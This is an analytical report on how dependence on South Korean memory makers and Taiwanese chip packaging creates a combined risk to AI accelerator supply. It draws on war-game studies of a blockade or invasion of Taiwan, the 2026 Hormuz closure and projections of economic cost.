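Makers accept the loss because AI companies pay well and sign long contracts. Data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. In the third quarter, DRAM revenue rose by 24.5% from the previous quarter while unit shipments rose by only about 4%, so most of the increase came from higher prices. Car makers are among the worst affected because they take a long time to approve parts from new suppliers, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

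Supply is growing too slowly to close the gap. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, expects memory output to grow by 19% a year in bits. But Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK hynix's parent group, said that SK hynix's customers have asked for 60% to 100% more AI memory in 2027 than in 2026, and that "no company has meaningful new capacity coming online next year" (Moon, 2026, *South Korea’s SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical*). A new fab costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to build, and Counterpoint expects the main new fabs to open only in 2028. Samsung has effectively sold all its HBM for 2027, and long-term contracts cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*.

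In an emergency, memory makers could switch more wafers from phone and laptop memory to HBM, much as TSMC could divert logic capacity. They would first need more bonding and testing equipment and more machines for making vias, which Patel and colleagues call the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM lines. Many of the lines they could convert are in South Korea, so conversion would help after a fire at one plant but much less if a war stopped production across the country.

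Losing Korean output would also leave AI servers short of ordinary DRAM. Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system comes with 1.5 terabytes of it, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. Data centres are installing more CPUs for each accelerator, partly to run AI agents. A buyer who found HBM from another country would still need ordinary DRAM, and Korean companies earn two-thirds of that market's revenue.

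Howell also warns that memory makers may eventually build too much capacity. Investors share that fear, and shares in Samsung and SK hynix had fallen to about half their peaks by November 2026 despite record profits. Overcapacity would hurt the companies, but idle production lines outside South Korea would give accelerator makers some protection against a Korean stoppage.

### How far Korea's share could fall

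A committee of the National Academy of Engineering of Korea warned in 2026 that South Korea's share of HBM revenue could fall from 79.9% in 2025 to between 55% and 60% in 2029. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea may have just one year to defend its memory chip lead*, the committee cited the progress of Chinese makers and the growing power of American technology companies that want HBM customised for their own chips. It also thinks Korea's share of the DRAM market could fall from 66% to around 50%.

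The HBM projection describes what could happen if Korea fails to respond, and the committee used it to press for government support and looser limits on researchers' working hours. According to Counterpoint, the Korean share has so far risen, from 79% in the first quarter of 2026 to 83% in the second.

Even if the share falls that far, South Korea would still account for more than half of the world's HBM revenue, and its output could still grow. If the world market doubled between 2025 and 2029, a 55% share would equal 110% of the entire 2025 market, compared with the 79.9% that Korean companies had that year. A stoppage in South Korea would then remove more memory than it would have in 2025, although the world would also have more HBM from elsewhere to fall back on.

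## How the two dependencies combine into one risk

Taiwan's packaging plants and South Korea's memory plants make parts of the same accelerators, and extra supply of one part cannot make up for a shortage of the other. A war in either place alone could therefore stop most accelerator production.

### The scarcest part sets the output

An accelerator needs fixed amounts of logic, packaging and memory. The number of accelerators the industry can finish is:

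accelerators = the smallest of (L ÷ l), (C ÷ c) and (H ÷ h)

L, C and H are the monthly supplies of logic dies, CoWoS packages and HBM stacks, and l, c and h are the amounts of each that one accelerator uses.

Suppose one accelerator needs two logic dies, one package and eight memory stacks, as Blackwell does, and the industry can make 400,000 dies, 100,000 packages and 880,000 stacks a month. These supply figures are invented, but they follow the pattern of recent years, with plenty of spare logic capacity but little spare packaging or memory capacity.

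| Case | Logic is enough for | Packaging is enough for | Memory is enough for | Accelerators finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 200,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 100,000 |
| 40% of logic lost | 120,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 100,000 |
| 80% of memory lost | 200,000 | 100,000 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Half of packaging lost | 200,000 | 50,000 | 110,000 | 50,000 |
| Half of packaging and half of memory lost | 200,000 | 50,000 | 55,000 | 50,000 |

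Losing 40% of logic does not reduce AI chip output here, because the industry had more logic than it could package. Losing 80% of memory leaves the Taiwanese packaging lines undamaged but mostly idle. Losing half of packaging and half of memory together reduces output no more than losing the packaging alone, because the remaining lines could not have used the missing memory.

The rule applies only once stocks of finished parts run out. Designers can also use less of a scarce part in each accelerator. With six memory stacks per accelerator instead of eight, the 176,000 stacks left in the memory case would be enough for about 29,000 accelerators instead of 22,000, but each would have a quarter less memory bandwidth.

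### The chance that at least one place stops

Let p be the chance that a crisis stops output in Taiwan in a given year, and q the chance that one stops output in South Korea. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither happens is (1 − p) × (1 − q). The chance of at least one stoppage is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq

If the annual risk were 4% for Taiwan and 2% for South Korea (both figures are invented), the combined risk would be 4% + 2% − 0.08%, or 5.92% a year. Over ten years, the combined risk would be about 46%, compared with 34% for Taiwan alone. A forecaster who considered only Taiwan would therefore miss a good part of the risk, even with a Korean war half as likely.

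One event could stop chip supply from both Taiwan and Korea, so treating the two risks as independent is a poor assumption. If they were independent, the chance of losing both supplies in the same year would be 0.08%. If one Taiwan crisis in three spread to Korea, the chance would be at least 1.3%, about 17 times higher.

The chance of at least one stoppage depends on whether the 2% includes Korean stoppages that spread from Taiwan. If it covers only wars that begin in Korea, the total stays near 5.9%, because a crisis that spreads from Taiwan has already stopped output. If it includes both, the formula counts some crises twice, and the correct total is 4% + 2% − 1.3%, or 4.7%.

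A crisis that stopped production in Korea as well as Taiwan would mainly make recovery slower. With Taiwan closed, companies would try to package accelerators in the United States and elsewhere, which would require Korean memory. Samsung, the world's second-largest contract chipmaker, would also be an obvious replacement for some of TSMC's logic production. A war that reached Korea would put both the memory supply and Samsung's replacement production at risk.

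### Taiwanese links in the memory chain

South Korea's memory industry already depends on Taiwan for some of its parts. SK hynix made its own base dies up to HBM3e, but in 2024 it chose TSMC to make them for HBM4, the generation that Nvidia's Rubin uses. The smallest-input rule therefore applies inside the memory stack as well:

stacks = the smaller of (DRAM dies ÷ 12) and (base dies ÷ 1)

If SK hynix had 12 million good DRAM dies but only 600,000 base dies, it could build 600,000 twelve-die stacks instead of a million. A long closure of Taiwan would therefore stop SK hynix from making its newest memory even if its Korean fabs kept running. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies in its own foundry, so its growing share of the market reduces the market's dependence on Taiwan. Micron also makes its own HBM4 base dies but has chosen TSMC for the next version, HBM4E.

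Micron would be the natural fallback in a Korean war, but it makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan. A Taiwan crisis could therefore remove much of Micron's output as well as TSMC's packaging. Micron's plants in Japan would then be the main source of DRAM outside Taiwan and Korea.

Trade figures show how closely the two industries are connected. In a November 2026 report, South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, described Taiwan as the link between Korean chipmakers and American buyers (*Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain*, The Korea Times, 2026). Taiwan's share of South Korea's AI-related exports rose from 8% in 2023 to 14.8% in the year to June 2026 (Im, *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens*, 2026). Half of the memory SK hynix exported from its Icheon and Cheongju plants over the past year went to Taiwan, yet American customers provided 69%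 of its revenue in 2025. The bank says much of the HBM sent to Taiwan ends up in the United States.

A stoppage in Taiwan would therefore leave Korean companies with memory they could not deliver in its usual form. They could sell some ordinary DRAM elsewhere, but HBM has little use until someone packages it. Chips made up almost half of South Korea's exports in October 2026, so the loss would quickly hurt the national economy. The Bank of Korea lists disruption at overseas production hubs among the risks to those exports, along with lower American spending on AI, falling memory prices and shortages of key equipment and materials.

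Both industries also buy from the same toolmakers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest layers of advanced logic chips and of the newest DRAM. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix all need them. If a war damaged fabs in both Taiwan and South Korea, all three would order replacements from ASML, which cannot quickly build more.

### How a war in one place could reach the other

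*The United States and its allies must be ready* (2023) concludes that a major war between the United States and China would probably spread to Korea unless it ended quickly. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, conducted the study for the US Defense Department through workshops and interviews. The study considers a joint Chinese and North Korean attack unlikely, because the two governments distrust each other, but finds several other routes to war in both places more plausible.

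One of them is geographic. China's short-range missiles are numerous and hard to intercept, but they can reach many American bases in Japan only by flying over the Korean peninsula. China might also attack the American bases in South Korea, which are close to its own coast. The largest, Camp Humphreys, is in Pyeongtaek, where Samsung is expanding HBM production.

The two conflicts are also linked because the United States would need the same precision missiles, interceptors and surveillance aircraft in both places, and it has limited numbers of each. If it sent forces to Taiwan, North Korea might attack while the United States was busy, or attack first out of fear. A war that began in Korea could also draw in China, which would not want the North to collapse and leave American troops near its border.

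The Atlantic Council then tested these routes in two tabletop exercises set in 2030, Guardian Tiger I and II, in which officials and experts played out a crisis in turns. The Council's *A rising nuclear double-threat in East Asia* describes both. More than sixty people took part. Three groups played the American side at different levels, from the White House to the commanders in Korea, and others played the leaders of China, North Korea and American allies.

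The Guardian Tiger I exercise began with a limited North Korean attack on South Korean forces, followed by chemical weapons. With North Korea's permission, China sent troops and aircraft into the country to restrain the Americans and South Koreans. The organisers ran two versions, which differed in how the United States commanded its forces in the region. In one, North Korea exploded a small nuclear weapon at sea, and the American players could not agree on a response. In the other, it fired one at a naval base in South Korea, and the allies answered with conventional strikes and then opened negotiations, partly to avoid a war with China. Neither version had spread to Taiwan by the end of play.

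The Guardian Tiger II exercise began with a Chinese invasion and near-total blockade of Taiwan, and the war spread to Korea. South Korea condemned the invasion but refused to let American troops on its territory take part. Even so, China declared a closed zone in the Yellow Sea, off South Korea's west coast, and later fired missiles at Japan over the peninsula. As the war went on, North Korea tested missiles, then attacked American bases in the South, and finally used a small nuclear weapon on a South Korean airbase. The United States and South Korea responded with an offensive to remove the North Korean government, although the Taiwan war had left them short of munitions. The exercise director judged that the offensive would probably stall before reaching Pyongyang, and that Taiwan might fall while American forces were fighting in Korea.

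The closed zone in the Yellow Sea may matter as much for chip supply as the fighting. Incheon airport, which handles most of South Korea's air freight, is on the Yellow Sea coast. HBM bound for Taiwan's packaging plants could be stuck in Korea even if no missile hit a fab.

Guardian Tiger cannot show how likely a double war is, because its designers chose conditions that would tend to produce one. A simulation in Seoul suggests that a milder crisis over Taiwan might not spread to Korea. The European Values Center for Security Policy, a Czech think tank, ran it in July 2025 with 17 players, in two rounds about a selective Chinese quarantine of Taiwan. The North Korean team stayed on standby. Toman, Jerzewski and Janda (2026), in *East Asia Regional Crisis Simulation*, conclude that China would at first want to keep South Korea out of an American-led coalition, and so would probably not encourage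 North Korean attacks. In a full war, it might instead press the North to attack to divert American forces.

Together, the exercises suggest that a quarantine would mainly threaten Taiwan's output, while a long war over Taiwan would threaten Korea's too. A single figure for the correlation between the two risks would hide this difference.

Some critics accept the danger but reject the Atlantic Council's remedy. The Defense Post commentary *The US Can't Fight Two Wars in East Asia* argues that the United States should give priority to one conflict instead of planning as though it could fight both. *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (Garlauskas, Park and Imai, 2026) describes the newest exercise in the series, Guardian Tiger III, in which more than a hundred people from seven countries played out a series of North Korean nuclear attacks in 2032. The exercise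 doesn't settle the matter because it dealt with how to respond to such attacks, not with simultaneous wars.

### The Hormuz closure of 2026

Taiwan and South Korea can also suffer at the same time without any fighting in East Asia, because both import their fuel and helium. After the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, shipping mostly stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and a third of its helium normally pass through the strait. Taiwan and South Korea each get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, and chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and as an inert gas.

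The headline of Tom's Hardware's early report *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* described the blockade as "days away from crippling Taiwan's semiconductor industry", but the article reported that Taiwan had secured gas until mid-May.

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) argued that even a long closure would probably not stop AI chip production. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption, but that cost it only about $3 billion, roughly 3% of its revenue. Gas prices in Asia had risen by about 70%, but Epoch AI thought that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs.

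Its example of a $40,000 Nvidia accelerator shows why. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia pays its suppliers $10,000. If all of that went to TSMC at a 50% operating margin, TSMC would make a $5,000 profit. Electricity at 3% of TSMC's revenue would cost $300. If electricity prices rose tenfold, TSMC would pay $2,700 more and could still make a $2,300 profit without charging Nvidia more.

A shortage can also lead to rationing, which high profits do not prevent. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to cut off other businesses before chip fabs, and the United States to send gas if chip production were in danger. By one estimate, the chip industry uses 24% of the world's helium. Epoch AI argued, with less confidence, that the makers of AI chips and HBM could outbid almost everyone else for the helium that remained in a shortage. It warned that a wider war could change the outcome.

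The closure lasted far longer than the two-week ceasefire announced in April. Iran lifted its blockade in June but declared the strait shut again within days, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). American strikes resumed on 8 July. In August, ship-tracking data showed no Qatari gas tankers passing through, according to MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026). Traffic picked up in the autumn, but Qatar's transits in October were still a little over 30% of their pre-war level, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Hormuz LNG traffic hits highest in October since Iran war began*.

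Leading chipmakers kept producing throughout the Middle East helium supply shock. Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* attributes this to their varied suppliers, underground helium stores and stocks at the plants. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, 41% more than a year earlier, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Samsung forecast a nearly nine-fold rise in quarterly profit, according to The Standard's *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast* (2026).

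Revenue and profit are imperfect evidence, because higher prices raise both even when output falls. But TSMC's most advanced lines were full in the second quarter, and DRAM shipments grew by about 4% in the third. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, had heard of no plant closures by November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Smaller companies had more trouble. Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

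Epoch AI's forecast was right, largely for the reasons it gave. Chipmakers could pay more, and other countries had gas and helium to sell them. VnExpress' *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* (2026) reports that the price of helium for immediate delivery tripled and American exports rose by 70%. The result is good evidence that a distant shortage of fuel or helium would not by itself stop chip production in both places. It is much weaker evidence about a blockade of Taiwan, where tankers could not reach the island at any price and the gas in storage would last less than two weeks.

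The closure also left Taiwan and South Korea relying on the same replacement helium supplier, the United States. Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported helium and similar gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). In the first half of 2026, the American share of those purchases rose from under 4% to nearly 60%, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The United States is now the largest supplier to South Korea and Japan too, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Russia restricted its helium exports in April, which left buyers with fewer alternatives.

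American helium has to cross the Pacific as a liquid at −269°C, in tanks that can hold it for only about 45 days before it boils away. A ship that waited outside a closed port for several weeks could lose much of its cargo. Much of the American supply also comes from a single plant in Wyoming, so an accident there would now leave Taiwan and South Korea short at the same time.

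## How a Taiwan Strait crisis could stop chip output

During the Hormuz closure, Taiwan bought gas and helium from other countries at higher prices, and its fabs kept running. In a crisis around Taiwan, ships might not deliver them at any price. China could quarantine Taiwan, blockade it, seize its outlying islands or invade. A quarantine might barely affect chip exports, while an invasion would probably stop production within days and could destroy the fabs.

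### A quarantine

In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard ships and other law-enforcement vessels would control traffic to and from Taiwan. China would aim to make ships and aircraft follow its rules, not to seal the island. The Washington think tank CSIS distinguishes this from a blockade, in which the military would cut off most traffic. CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* presents two quarantine scenarios, based on tabletop exercises, private consultations and surveys of experts. It does not estimate how likely a quarantine would be to succeed.

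China would have a legal reason to prefer a quarantine to a blockade. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), the transcript of a public event, former US Pacific Fleet commander Scott Swift explains that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war under international law. China considers Taiwan part of its territory, so it could present inspections as ordinary policing. Swift adds that it could justify them by citing breaches of Chinese law on making or exporting chips. China might then let phone chips leave but hold back accelerators bound for the United States.

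Chip exports could continue under a quarantine that covered only ships, because finished accelerators and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are light and valuable enough to travel by air. However, the fabs' power supply depends on natural gas, which can reach Taiwan only by sea. If tanker captains accepted Chinese inspections, the fabs would keep their power and customers might notice only delays. But if insurers cancelled their cover or shipowners refused to sail, the gas would run out as quickly as in a blockade.

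Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argues in Fox News (2026) that continued pressure could make insurers, shipping firms and airlines scale back their business in Taiwan, isolating the island without a formal blockade. If the airlines left too, accelerators would pile up there. In *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), a CSIS study of blockades, commercial traffic also stops after China boards and seizes several ships.

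The research firm Rhodium Group describes a scenario with a better outcome, in which China tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports for several weeks and American warships escort commercial vessels through without incident. Both studies assumed their outcomes in order to work out the consequences, so neither is evidence about what shipowners would do. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz did mostly stop in 2026, but that was during an open war.

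China has already begun to police some of the waters that a quarantine would cover. It publicised at least seven coast guard patrols east of Taiwan between June and the end of November 2026 (The Straits Times, *Taiwan condemns post-election Chinese coast guard patrol*). On 4 July it sent a patrol to replace one already there (Jackson and Blanchard, 2026, *China Launches Coast Guard Patrol East Of Taiwan Despite International Pushback*). China's coast guard says the patrols keep navigation orderly, and in September a spokesperson described "strengthening control" over the area (People's Daily, 2026, *China Coast Guard patrols waters east of Taiwan Island*). Taiwan says it has jurisdiction over these waters, and its officials believe China is practising for a blockade.

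Taiwan's east coast matters because relief supplies would probably arrive there. In August, Taiwan's navy and coast guard held their first joint anti-blockade drill and escorted a merchant ship to ports in eastern Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan Navy, Coast Guard hold first joint anti-blockade drill* (2026).

### A blockade

A blockade would stop all ships and aircraft, not only those carrying banned goods, according to The Strategist's *The Taiwan scenarios 1*. So from the first day, finished chips, including AI accelerators, could not leave Taiwan, and its packaging plants would receive no more HBM from South Korea. TSMC's fabs could keep making wafers until they ran short of electricity, chemicals, gases or spare parts.

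Fuel is the clearest limit on chip output in a crisis. Taiwan imports more than 97% of its energy and generates about 43% of its electricity from gas and 35% from coal, according to Jonathan Walberg and Ethan Connell in the Taipei Times (2026). Early in 2026 it had enough gas in storage for 10 to 11 days. In July, TVBS's *紐時示警中共「準封鎖」！台灣天然氣僅撐11天 賴總統急兵推* (2026) reported at least 11 days. The legal minimum will rise to 14 days in 2027, while Japan holds about two months' supply. Taiwan has about seven weeks of coal and 150 days of oil, but it cannot easily replace gas with oil in power generation.

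The table below combines the power shares above with CSIS's calculations of what would happen to Taiwan's electricity if no deliveries got through. The 57% figure is the share of electricity that would remain without gas if other power plants kept to their normal output.

| Time since the closure | What has run out | Electricity left | Effect on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Nothing | 100% | No accelerators leave and no HBM arrives |
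| About day 10 | Gas | About 57% | Fabs can run if others lose power |
| Weeks 7 to 9 | Coal | About 20% | All manufacturing stops |
| Weeks 20 to 26 | Oil | About 16% | Fabs remain closed |

If Taiwan ran out of natural gas, TSMC's normal demand (8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024) would equal about a seventh of the remaining electricity supply, and the government could keep the fabs open by cutting off other users. If coal ran out too, TSMC would need two-fifths of the remaining electricity, and CSIS considers that whole supply enough only for emergency services. Defense News (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that point.

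A power shortage could therefore close the fabs after ten days to about nine weeks, depending on how the government rationed electricity. TSMC's share of electricity use has probably grown since 2024, which would make it harder to keep supplying the fabs. The government would also have less reason to supply them while customers could not collect the chips.

Imported materials would run down during the same weeks. Liquid helium boils away in its shipping tanks within weeks, and replacement parts for ASML's lithography machines have to come from abroad. Stocks of parts and chemicals are harder to estimate than fuel stocks, and a shortage of just one essential item could stop a production line.

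A blockade without missile strikes would leave the buildings and machines intact. A sudden power cut could still ruin the wafers inside the machines, so TSMC would lose less by shutting down its lines in an orderly way before the fuel ran out. Chinese strikes on the power grid would make recovery much slower. Matthew Cancian, who helped run the CSIS study, points out in CSIS's transcript that Ukraine can bring in supplies through Romania and Poland when Russia attacks its grid, but Taiwan has no land borders.

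#### The blockade war games

CSIS played out a blockade 26 times. In its scenario, set in 2028, China declares a zone around Taiwan and orders every ship entering it to stop first at a Chinese port for inspection. Ships that refuse face search, seizure or attack. Each side then has four levels of force:

- China can board ships with its coast guard and maritime militia, attack them with submarines and mines, attack them openly, or strike Taiwan and American bases.
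- Taiwan can keep its forces close to shore or send them out to fight. The United States can help only inside the zone, or attack Chinese forces elsewhere, including on the mainland.

The organisers fixed the level of force for both sides in 21 games and let the players raise or lower it in the other five. Each turn represented a week, and a typical game lasted 20 turns. After every turn, models calculated which merchant ships were available, how much cargo got through and how that affected Taiwan's electricity and economy. The study left out nuclear weapons and assumed that Taiwan would resist.

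Cancian reports that Taiwan's forces could defeat a blockade run only by the coast guard and other non-military vessels, but struggled once China used any military force. Without American forces in the fight, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships bound for Taiwan, even when the United States kept Taiwan supplied with munitions. At that rate, about 22 of every 100 ships would remain after three voyages.

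American intervention usually kept Taiwan supplied, but with heavy losses. In one game, China attacked shipping offshore while American and Taiwanese warships escorted convoys from Japan. The United States and Taiwan together lost more than a hundred merchant ships. Taiwan's electricity production fell as low as 35% of its peacetime level and recovered fully by the end of the 20 weeks. Even a successful defence could therefore leave chip fabs short of power for weeks. Two of the five free-play games grew into a general war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

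The games show how a blockade might develop under chosen conditions, but not how likely any outcome is, and real governments might settle sooner than the players did. In every scenario, gas ran out in about ten days. Fuel results like this are more reliable than the battle results because they depend mainly on known stocks.

With larger stocks and other preparations, Taiwan would still have 80% of its electricity in week eight even if nothing got through. If it moved further from coal and nuclear power towards gas and renewables, it would have only 20%. Taiwan has applied to restart closed nuclear reactors, but Walberg and Connell do not expect the first to run before 2028.

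Aircraft could bring in only a small fraction of the cargo Taiwan needs, but they might be much more useful for exporting chips. At $40,000 each, a thousand accelerators are worth $40 million, so a few flights could carry a valuable load if China let them through.

#### China's blockade drills

China's military has become faster at surrounding Taiwan. Doing so took four days in a 2022 exercise, two days in 2023 and less than 24 hours in 2024, according to The Strategist. The 2022 exercise followed a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, and included missile launches into the surrounding sea. China's most recent large named exercise, Justice Mission 2025, took place in December 2025.

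In early November 2026 China held an even larger naval exercise without announcing it. The Straits Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* reports that the navy and coast guard had more than 100 vessels across the western Pacific and around Taiwan at one point. The ships came from three regional commands and practised attacks on other militaries and on cities. A Taiwanese security official thought China was rehearsing both a blockade and wider operations in the Pacific. An unnamed foreign intelligence source said the secrecy appeared deliberate, because it put pressure on Taiwan without provoking a diplomatic backlash.

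China's defence ministry did not comment, although China has described its aircraft carrier's part in the operation as routine. The official's count has no published breakdown, but other figures also show more ships near Taiwan. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports that Taiwan's defence ministry detected an average of 7.67 Chinese naval vessels a day in November, the highest monthly average of 2026.

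Air activity has not grown in the same way. The ministry counted 294 Chinese military flights in November, the most in any month of 2026 but 27% fewer than in November 2025. It counted 49 on 2 November, the highest daily total of the year, and none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections.

### Seizing outlying islands

Taiwan governs several small islands far from its main chip plants. Kinmen and Matsu are just off the Chinese coast, Penghu is in the Taiwan Strait, and Pratas is in the South China Sea. None has a TSMC fab, so China could take any of them without directly stopping chip output. Insurers might then raise prices or cancel cover for ships and aircraft near Taiwan, and foreign engineers might leave. If the fighting spread no further, the fabs would survive and exports could recover quickly.

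Penghu would be the most serious loss for the fabs. It lies off Taiwan's west coast, where all three of Taiwan's gas terminals are located, in Kaohsiung, Taichung and Taoyuan. From Penghu, China could threaten gas tankers with less warning, and Taiwan might lose its gas supply even without a declared blockade.

Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, describe a 2001 argument by the analysts Piers Wood and Charles Ferguson that China could take Taiwan in stages. It could begin with Kinmen and nearby islands, move on to Penghu and then attack Taiwan's west coast. China would have superior numbers at each stage, and the United States might not treat the early steps as an attack on Taiwan itself. Cancian suggests that China has a reason to hold back, because seizing islands might push Taiwan further away from it and closer to the United States.

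In a November 2026 drill, eight Chinese civilian vessels formed and dismantled a floating bridge about 800 metres long in Dacheng Bay, 280 kilometres from Taiwan's main island, according to satellite images reported in The Korea Times' *Chinese military tests new Taiwan landing tactics in coastal drills* (2026). Such a bridge could bring heavy equipment ashore from deeper water, which would give China more places to land. A security official said the troops were practising the "swift seizure of small islands" but that the barges would be vulnerable in wartime.

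Chinese coast guard ships entered restricted waters around Kinmen four times between 2 and 9 November, in groups of four, according to Connell. These entries help China assert control there without the forces a landing would require.

### An invasion

An invasion would threaten everything a fab needs at once. Bloomberg Economics describes how one might unfold in a February 2026 report that Insurance Journal (2026) reprinted. China would probably begin with missile strikes on Taiwan, and perhaps on nearby American bases, with little warning. Cyberattacks or cuts to undersea cables could shut off the fabs' utilities. China would probably also blockade the island, which would stop exports and supplies.

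If Taiwan were attacked, the fabs might lose their staff first. Bloomberg Economics thinks engineers may be reluctant to work under attack, and Yadav and Reason say advanced lithography machines might not run properly for even a day unattended. The fabs could therefore stop within hours even if no missile came near them. Gas stocks and chemical supplies would hardly matter in that case, though they would determine how long production lasted in a blockade.

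The fabs might not survive a conflict. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial areas, so Bloomberg Economics thinks even precise strikes might damage chip plants. The machines could also be damaged without a direct hit if they lost power, cooling or clean air.

CSIS played a war game of a Chinese landing 24 times for its main study of an invasion, *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023). The games included a base case, more pessimistic and more optimistic cases, a case in which Taiwan fights alone, and one called Ragnarok. According to CSIS's summary, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing in most scenarios, and Taiwan kept its autonomy. Bloomberg Economics expects that without American help, China would probably overwhelm Taiwan's defences quickly.

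In CSIS's war games, American and allied forces lost tens of thousands of personnel, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships while defending Taiwan. Taiwan's economy was in ruins even when China lost. A successful defence would keep the fabs out of Chinese hands, but would not guarantee that they could soon make chips again. American intervention might even prolong the damage, because Taiwan could hold out for months instead of falling quickly.

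### Whether captured fabs would run

If China captured the fabs intact, it would still need foreign companies to keep them running. TSMC's most advanced processes use ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which ASML is not allowed to sell to China. The machines need regular service and replacement parts. Bloomberg News reported in 2024 that ASML could disable the machines in Taiwan remotely. Even if it didn't, the fabs would gradually lose capacity as parts wore out. Yadav and Reason think a TSMC under Chinese occupation would be unlikely to stay at the leading edge indefinitely.

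China would also need the engineers who know how to run the processes. Yadav and Reason thought it unlikely that Taiwan could evacuate them by sea, because Taiwan would have to identify the irreplaceable staff correctly, and they would have to be willing to return if needed. Engineers who stayed could refuse to work, though some might keep working for the pay or under pressure.

Taiwan could damage the plants itself. Yadav and Reason doubt that a threat to blow them up would deter China, which has political reasons for wanting the island. Carrying out the threat would also destroy Taiwan's most valuable industry and might weaken American interest in helping. They find sabotage of key equipment more credible. One possible target is the masks that carry circuit patterns, which require delicate equipment and chemicals to make. Chen Ming-tong, who then headed Taiwan's National Security Bureau,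 said in 2022 that the "golden hen", meaning the chip industry, would not lay golden eggs for China.

Sanctions are a weaker obstacle. Yadav and Reason expect foreign governments to impose them after an invasion but doubt they would last, because they would hurt every country involved. A government that needed chips for its car and phone makers might prefer buying from Chinese-run fabs to keeping sanctions in place. To make AI accelerators, however, China would also have to obtain HBM from Korean companies or make enough of its own.

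These obstacles make a quick restart after an invasion unlikely. A settlement could leave China with much more of the chip industry. In the blockade war games, when China used military force, the United States had to choose between joining the fight and accepting Taiwan's capitulation on Chinese terms. If Taiwan gave in before any strikes, its plants would be undamaged and most of its engineers would still be there. Freymann believes China's preferred plan is to take Taiwan without a fight. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, examines whether China could take over the chip industry this way.

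China would then have to bargain with the suppliers. If ASML and the American toolmakers withdrew, older production lines would probably keep running longer than the newest ones, which depend most on foreign machines. If they stayed, perhaps because their governments wanted the chips to keep coming, China could decide who bought TSMC's output, and American developers might lose their supply. Yadav and Reason warn that China could use the fabs to remove the shortage of computing power that holds back its own AI companies.

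### What a crisis would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output. It puts the loss from a blockade at 5%, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026). The estimates add up losses from missing chips, lower trade and falling financial markets, using these assumptions:

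| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output of advanced electronics | 60% | 75% outside China |
| Fall in output of other goods that use chips | 30% | 65% outside China |
| Trade between the United States and China | 50% tariffs | Stops completely |
| Tariffs by American allies on China | 25% | 50% |
| Loss of global output in the first year | 5% | 9.6% |

Chip losses are the largest cause of the projected economic damage in some countries. Bloomberg Economics expects a war to shrink South Korea's economy by 23%, including 15.5 points from chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. China's economy would shrink by 11% and the US economy by 6.6%. For Taiwan, Bloomberg Economics assumed a 40% loss based on other modern wars instead of modelling it.

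The central assumption in Bloomberg Economics' estimate is that factories cut output in proportion to the chips they lose, because a car or phone missing one chip cannot be sold. Stockpiles would reduce the real loss, but shortages of chips that nobody else makes would increase it. Bloomberg Economics calculates that the loss would exceed 15% of global output if every industry that uses chips stopped completely. The estimate also assumes a year-long war, although Bloomberg Economics thinks a few months is plausible. A shorter war would reduce the trade losses but would not bring back damaged fabs any sooner.

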